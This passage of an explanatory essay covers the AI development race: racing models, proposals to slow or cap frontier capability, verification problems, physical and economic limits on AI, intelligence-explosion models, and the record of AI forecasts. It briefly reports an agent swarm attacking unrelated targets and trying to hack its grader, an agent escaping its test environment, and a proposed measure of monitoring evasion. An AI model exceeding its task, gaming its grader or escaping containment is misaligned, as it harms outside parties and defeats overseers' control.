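Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, because the second-best team tends to be closer behind the leader. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from about 42 percent to about 67 percent.

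In the model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two teams in the same example then both choose full safety, and there is no disaster, because giving up safety would improve a team's odds only slightly and the team wouldn't know whether it needed the improvement. When both capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is again 42 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about one another and about themselves, but in this example it is greatest, at about 56 percent, when each team knows only its own capability.

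Both sides of the argument about racing can use these results. Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for safety is correct in the model, since *s* rises with *D*. But his plan would also raise *e*, because it presents a rival's victory as intolerable. The model also makes simplifying assumptions: teams can't make agreements or share safety research, each unit of safety always reduces speed by the same amount, and everyone knows how dangerous cutting corners is. The outcome may be worse for real developers, because a team that underestimates the danger would cut more corners. But sharing safety research could help everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither country gained from an accident on the other side.

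### Amodei's plan to slow down

People who fear this outcome have proposed that developers choose a different one. Geoffrey Irving's October essay in *TIME* called for a pause, but most proposals from AI companies are milder. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* covered an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 employees of AI companies joined that summer's call.

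Dario Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

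His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

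Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally awkward because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver.

Supporters of racing have a good objection to slowing down, set out by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Researchers learn how to control advanced AI mainly by studying it, and may need its help with the research. If so, slowing progress in capability also slows progress in safety, and the delay doesn't help. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His argument works if what people learn from present models carries over to much stronger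 ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Amodei wants to change the trajectory of AI, not halt it or set a final limit on it, and he thinks this would affect the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, partly agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that carelessness can increase the danger, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good work can make it very small.

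### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November and proposed limits on the capability of AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that AI should give people more power and leave them in control. They consider this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the more specific argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is an unusual position for a company trying to build superintelligence, because most warnings about it concern AI with the wrong goals.

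The limits would be a ceiling that people agree to impose and can raise later. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had been moving toward this for some time. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it had asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement. In the new proposal, it also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

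The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, because a limit that loosens on proof of safety can still bind, as it does for drug companies. But a drug regulator has a test, inspectors and penalties. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

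They did suggest a measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to share a metric called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers also express it as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and published its own scores.

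Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit, because it describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text. It does not measure anything the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for good work on tasks such as science problems and programming.

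The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o1, although o1 was more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could change the number by altering how they train or test a model, and that a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of training. He would also measure a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Nobody can combine these measures into one simple limit, so they would be harder to write into an agreement, but also harder to cheat.

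Governments have begun to make similar proposals. On the day Altman and Brockman published theirs, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Unlike Amodei and Altman, Burnham starts with the agreement he wants and does not say how fast or how far AI should develop.

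### A rival that does not stop

The simplest objection to all these plans is that somebody may refuse to take part. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, America's lead would shrink, and in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes developers take more risks for the rest of the race. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, the pause could also give a dictatorship permanent power. A partial agreement could then be worse than none, because the most careful developers would lose the lead.

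According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as tightening controls on chips. This is a fair answer if the lead is long enough to allow for those precautions. But his slowdown relies on America staying ahead, so it is partly a way of racing more carefully. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should join an agreement whose sponsors also want to cut off its supply of chips.

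Some critics suspect the motives of those calling for a slower race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for profit can make AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning when he called for a slower race, and that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. A slowdown tends to favor whichever company is ahead. Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it, even if it also persuades rivals to copy its safety practices. He thinks it could persuade them just as well from second place.

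### Checking that everyone complies

An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone could verify limits on AI, and whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. Satellites can find the enormous data centers needed to train the largest models, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so an agreement that relied on watching large sites would gradually stop working.

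Anthropic's experience with outside evaluators shows that even a company willing to be evaluated may withhold a good deal. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It then let METR investigate how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The reason is understandable, but a rival would have to take METR's word for the findings, and Chinese and American inspectors would presumably trust each other less.

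Even the published loss curves are hard to compare because each company measures loss with its own code. As oaoage explains, outsiders can compare how quickly the curves fall but not the loss values themselves. Companies would need a common test before they could adopt a shared limit.

### Rejecting the danger

Jensen Huang and Donald Trump reject the premise. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's view of the competition: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September, Trump phoned Huang, who was onstage at a conference, and called the fear of AI a hoax. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang would not use the word "hoax" but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. Later that month, Huang put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and said that the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else.

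If they are right, slowing down does a lot of harm without any benefit. Amodei himself describes this harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, about six million people would die for each year of delay. Supporters of a slowdown can answer with the same arithmetic. Six million is less than a tenth of one percent of the people alive, so a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. But someone who thinks the risk is zero will not believe that a delay would lower it.

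Huang's zero applies only to the years before 2030, so a person could agree with him and still worry about 2035. He had also said a few weeks earlier that a company should pause or slow down if it felt that its work was out of control, which is close to what Amodei wants. Huang also says that companies will never ship products before they are ready, which, as Dina points out, is different from saying that they should go as fast as possible.

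Trump's opinion matters whether or not it is correct, because companies can admit evaluators on their own, but they need the federal government's help to coordinate without antitrust risk, and only governments can make an agreement with China. In a September headline, the *New York Times* summarized his position as the view that a smart president is all it would take to rein in AI. A president who believes that has little reason to seek a treaty with China.

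## Whether AI capability has a limit and how near it is

Huang and Amodei disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but both expect AI to become far more capable. So does anyone who thinks the race has a finish line. If AI stopped improving next year, nobody would build a superintelligence, so nobody could dominate the world with one or lose control of one.

AI capability surely has a ceiling, since the matter and energy within anyone's reach are finite, but that ceiling could lie in several places. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) puts the highest at the limits of intelligence itself, which would bind even an ideal reasoner. Lower ceilings might come from having the energy of only one star, or from silicon chips, neural networks, or the training data that people can collect. Progress could also stall before reaching any of these. Ord points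 out that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume, without saying so, that it would stop only at the highest ceiling.

### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which sets the firmest physical limit on today's kind of computing. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

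Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip as up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases more than one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on *N*-bit numbers erases between *N* and *N* log *N* bits, or 16 to 64 bits here. The H100 therefore uses roughly 4 million to 16 million times the minimum.

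Engineers could not recover most of that with the present type of chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate that the best possible chip of this type would be about 200 times as efficient as the processors of 2023. A transistor that ran at Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, so the paper allows 10 to 100 times as much energy for each stored bit. Wires are an even bigger problem. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation, and the energy efficiency of wires has hardly improved for a decade or two. The uncertainty is large, and the range for transistor switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

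At 40 percent a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 16 years, which would put the limit around 2039. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a summary of figures from the analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's computing per watt rose 47 percent in the first chip generation after the H100's and 83 percent in the second. Together these gains make a factor of about 2.7, leaving a factor of roughly 75.

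But this ceiling applies only to one type of chip and to how much it can do with each joule. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, and Ho and his co-authors exclude such "reversible" designs. Developers can also use more energy. The Sun gives off about 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's electricity generation. The human brain uses no more power than a dim light bulb, so energy can't be what keeps a machine from matching a person.

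### Problems that more intelligence does not solve

Some problems stay hard no matter how intelligent the solver is. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten days. An AI that understood the atmosphere perfectly would have the same limit, because the error starts in the measurements.

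Ord mentions such chaotic systems and the behavior of other agents among the limits that even an ideal reasoner would face. Against someone who picks at random in rock-paper-scissors, a superintelligence would win a third of its games, just as a child would. One such limit has been proven in cryptography. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the encrypted text except the message's length, because the text could equally stand for any message of that length. Ord also notes that an ideal reasoner would still have to run experiments. A medical trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, no matter who designs it.

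These limits are certain, but they apply to people too, so they don't prevent an AI from being far more capable than people. There is also often a way around them. Someone who can't predict March's weather can still build a roof, and an eavesdropper who can't break a cipher may be able to bribe a clerk. The limits matter most when a plan depends on one particular prediction, as a disarming strike on a nuclear power would.

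### Power, chips, data and money

Limits on inputs are much closer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, finds that the computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch says these trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays as signals travel and chips wait for one another). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the current pace, developers would make the 400-fold increase between the two in less than four years, by about early 2029.

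Training runs are also growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training runs grow. Unless developers keep training for longer, the largest run will need double the share of the world's new chips each year. If it needed 2 percent this year, it would need all of them in under six years.

The scarcest input keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in 2025 it was advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which connect and feed processors, rather than the processors themselves. Huang expects next year's shortage to be of land, power and construction. *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？*, from the Chinese business outlet 砺石商业评论 (2026), reports on an October podcast in which one of Huang's interviewers cited announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of chips but sites for only 35 to 40. The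 other interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the world will add 43 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027, more than all that exists today, and 40 more in 2028. If so, total power for AI would roughly double in 2027 and then grow by only about half in 2028, although better chips would get more computing out of each gigawatt.

Large sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that data centers of more than a gigawatt take several years to build, and that significant upgrades to chip plants take about two. At that time, Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data center by January 2028. Construction time seems to slow scaling somewhat less than it appeared to then.

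Training data may run short before power does. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, suggests that text may already be scarce for training at 2026 levels of computing and will probably be very scarce at 2028 to 2030 levels. Developers can partly replace text with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. Nobody knows how much this will help with skills that are hard to check.

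Money is perhaps the least predictable input. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, growing fourfold annually. At that rate, Anthropic alone would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year in three years, roughly 8 percent of the present US economy. Investors seem unlikely to fund this unless revenue grows almost as fast. In the podcast, Huang's interviewer estimated that AI developers would bring in about $200 billion this year and would need to double that in each of the next two years to justify the industry's spending. Huang answered that the leading laboratories account for only 25 to 30 percent of demand for computing. He has a reason to be optimistic about his own customers, but he also sees their orders.

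Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue to the end of the decade, but names a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. Either could happen within months. A developer with less money would still improve its AI, but more slowly, so neither would be a ceiling in the usual sense.

### What a scaling law predicts

Even if inputs keep growing, they may buy less and less. The scaling laws that Arbel and Tokson cite describe this. For computing power *C*, a common formula for a model's error is:

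error = *a* + *b* / *C*^0.05

Here *a* is the error that no model could remove, because nobody can predict every word of a text, and *b* is a constant. The second term is the reducible error. The exponent 0.05 is about what Jared Kaplan and his colleagues measured for language models in 2020.

Reducible error falls so slowly as computing power grows that AI can seem close to its limit. Ten times as much computing power divides the error by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which is a cut of about 11 percent. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21 percent. Halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰), which would take almost nine years if computing power grew fivefold a year.

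But error is an average over every word, and the words that depend on a particular ability may be rare. Suppose only one word in 500 of a mathematical text depends on following the argument, and the rest depend on grammar and vocabulary. A model that learned to follow the argument might lower its average error by only half a percent, yet go from useless to good at proofs.

Small changes in accuracy also matter more when a task is long. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a task of 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. This gain of less than one percentage point raises the average distance between mistakes from 100 steps to 1,000. Ord uses a similar example to warn that the time between failures grows toward infinity as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even though the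 AI has improved by only a finite amount. He thinks METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete behave somewhat like this, so even an infinite result would mean only perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of tasks.

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent still requires a tenfold cut in errors. If errors fell only as fast as the formula above predicts, no affordable amount of computing would achieve it. Much of the recent gain must therefore have come from better methods, especially reinforcement learning. Epoch's index of capabilities fits this explanation. Its leading score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A scaling law for one method can't be used to predict when somebody will find a better one.

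### Self-improvement and the exponent *r*

If AI finds the better methods, its progress depends on how much each improvement helps it make the next. A simple model is the equation dA/dt = A^r. *A* is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and *r* measures how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.4 if *r* is 0.5, by 2 if *r* is 1, and by about 2.8 if *r* is 1.5. Starting from *A* = 1:

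| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

If *r* is above 1, capability grows without bound before a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation would stop being accurate before then, but perhaps only after capability had increased enormously.

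Ord explains how economists' models of research lead to a value for *r*. *A* is the efficiency of AI software on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many produce only 2^λ times as much, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. The result is *r* = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6, growth explodes when β is 0.4 (*r* = 1.2) but not when β is 0.8 (*r* = 0.8).

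The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This would mean a large β in the equation.

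The chip example can also support the other side. While the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number or speed could have grown far more than the work required. But chip development also needs new factories, and designers who think faster don't get factories built faster.

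Factories are an example of Thorstad's second reason, bottlenecks. If AI did 90 percent of research instantly and people did the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to unlimited growth, but Ord points out that research at that speed would make a decade of progress each year, which would be dangerous even if the curve never changed shape.

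Thorstad is also unimpressed by the gains from better hardware, since exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvement in games such as chess. Ord replies to such claims that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and on the usual scale every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A rating that rises in a straight line can therefore also describe exponential growth in strength. Neither description is the single correct one, which makes it very hard to say whether intelligence as a whole shows diminishing returns.

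Ord argues that *r* leaves out the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to build its successor. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a successor can't start work until it is finished. However much each generation improves, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but developing a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades.

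A minimum generation time prevents infinite speed but still allows fast progress. Suppose AI takes 24 months to double its own speed, then 12, then 6, halving each time. Without a minimum, its speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, its speed after four years is only 64 times its starting speed, but from then on it doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would accelerate at first, then settle into very fast exponential growth, then plateau as capability approaches some ceiling. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on how returns behave over the whole range.

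Software may reach its ceiling before hardware does. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, the design of its chips, or the production of chips. If software stalled, AI could still design better chips, and robots could build more factories. These two hardware loops have longer delays and would start more slowly, but the paper argues that they could eventually become very fast too, with 20 to 30 orders of magnitude of growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) before AI reached physical limits.

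The type of explosion also affects who would benefit. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, since it would need nothing from outside. An explosion that also needed chip plants, mines and power stations would involve many countries. The finish-line view therefore depends mostly on the software loop, which could stall soonest if computing power for experiments became the bottleneck.

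### The capabilities and weaknesses of 2026

In mathematics, AI that learned from human work has not levelled off at about the human level. Some people had expected it to, because it would have nothing better to imitate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread.

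Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that no human-readable version exists and that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages. If AI has a limit in mathematics, it is above what the best mathematicians had achieved.

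In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Huang said in the October podcast that this took 10,000 AI agents and about $4 million of computing. He stressed that the agents built on decades of work by human mathematicians, and that the remaining difficulty was searching an enormous number of possibilities. If he is right, AI may be able to solve many other problems for the same reason. But mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on training with such checks, and suspects that performance may plateau where none are available.

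Ordinary office work provides some evidence for this. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it sets for employees. The tasks require judgment about what matters and when a result is good enough, and a program can't easily grade that judgment.

AI models' simplest failures are in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. Their average fell to about 86 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every attempt. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four independent answers all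 right only about 89 percent of the time. Vision accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

The test exaggerates how weak the models are, because it includes only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. The results also suggest that the degree of unreliability isn't fixed. The gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time was 80 percentage points for the worst of the 18 models and less than 8 for the best.

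Other tests show the same weakness. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), models' counting scores stayed between about 5 and 28 percent even as their overall scores rose. In an earlier round, every model failed the same roughly 62 percent of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53 percent of 8,573 wrong answers to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, usually about 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason.

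When models from different companies make the same mistakes, the cause is probably something they share, such as their general design or the kind of data they learned from. These shared mistakes are the best evidence in these results for a ceiling, but it would be a ceiling on present methods, since human eyes and brains show that better vision is possible. Models also do well on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly judged whether objects in a picture were within a given distance 71 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra scored 86 percent, although they answered different sets of questions.

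### Limits that exist and limits that are near

Most of the limits that certainly exist are far away or irrelevant. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is millions of times below what chips use now, and the unpredictability of weather limits human forecasters as much as machines. Neither is a reason to think that AI will stop near the human level.

The limits known to be near are on how fast developers can add inputs. Sites and power are likely to be short in 2027, text may be short already, and spending can't quadruple every year for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, predicts that growth in training compute will slow at the end of the decade for such reasons. A hundredfold increase in compute takes less than three years at fivefold annual growth, but almost seven if growth falls to twofold. A government that expects AGI by 2030 because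 of recent trends should allow for the delay a slowdown could cause.

The limits that would matter most to the race lie between these, and nobody knows where they are. Present methods may level off in vision, in judgment, or in work that nobody can check, and *r* may turn out to be below 1. The trend so far can't rule this out, because growth toward a limit can look exponential for a long time. People who expect a decisive lead can reasonably say that no known limit would prevent it, but they can't treat that as evidence that AI will get that far.

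## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of where AI leads, but people have also made many forecasts only a few years ahead, and the target dates of some have passed. The results show how well people can foresee the trajectory of AI, and whether success at that is evidence that they can foresee the endpoint.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the date moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey little more than a year before. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably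 explains much of the change.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked in 2023 about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were guessing.

Researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, in about 2050. In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student scored 90. But the researchers were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, when none could.

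### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and 80 specialists in AI and other possible dangers. For several months they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

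One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6 percent. FRI scored this question together with three about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. Four questions are a small sample, and the same improvement in AI reasoning probably affected all of them, so the errors should be treated more like one large error than like four independent ones.

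FRI started a larger panel of AI experts in 2025. Its median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI solved two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in the autumn of 2026. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it happened only about one year into the fifteen-year period the forecast covered.

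People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly new to professional work in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
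| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

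The benchmark forecasts were good, although some respondents had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent around the time of the survey. Respondents did worse on revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which was much lower than they expected.

Even one-year forecasts are often wrong. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48 percent hit rate is hard to interpret because forecasters can raise their hit rate by choosing safer predictions.

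### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The most influential trend in AI forecasting is METR's seven-month doubling time, mentioned earlier. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

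METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

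Progress was faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have reached a little over three hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above the forecast.

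The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the test to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023.

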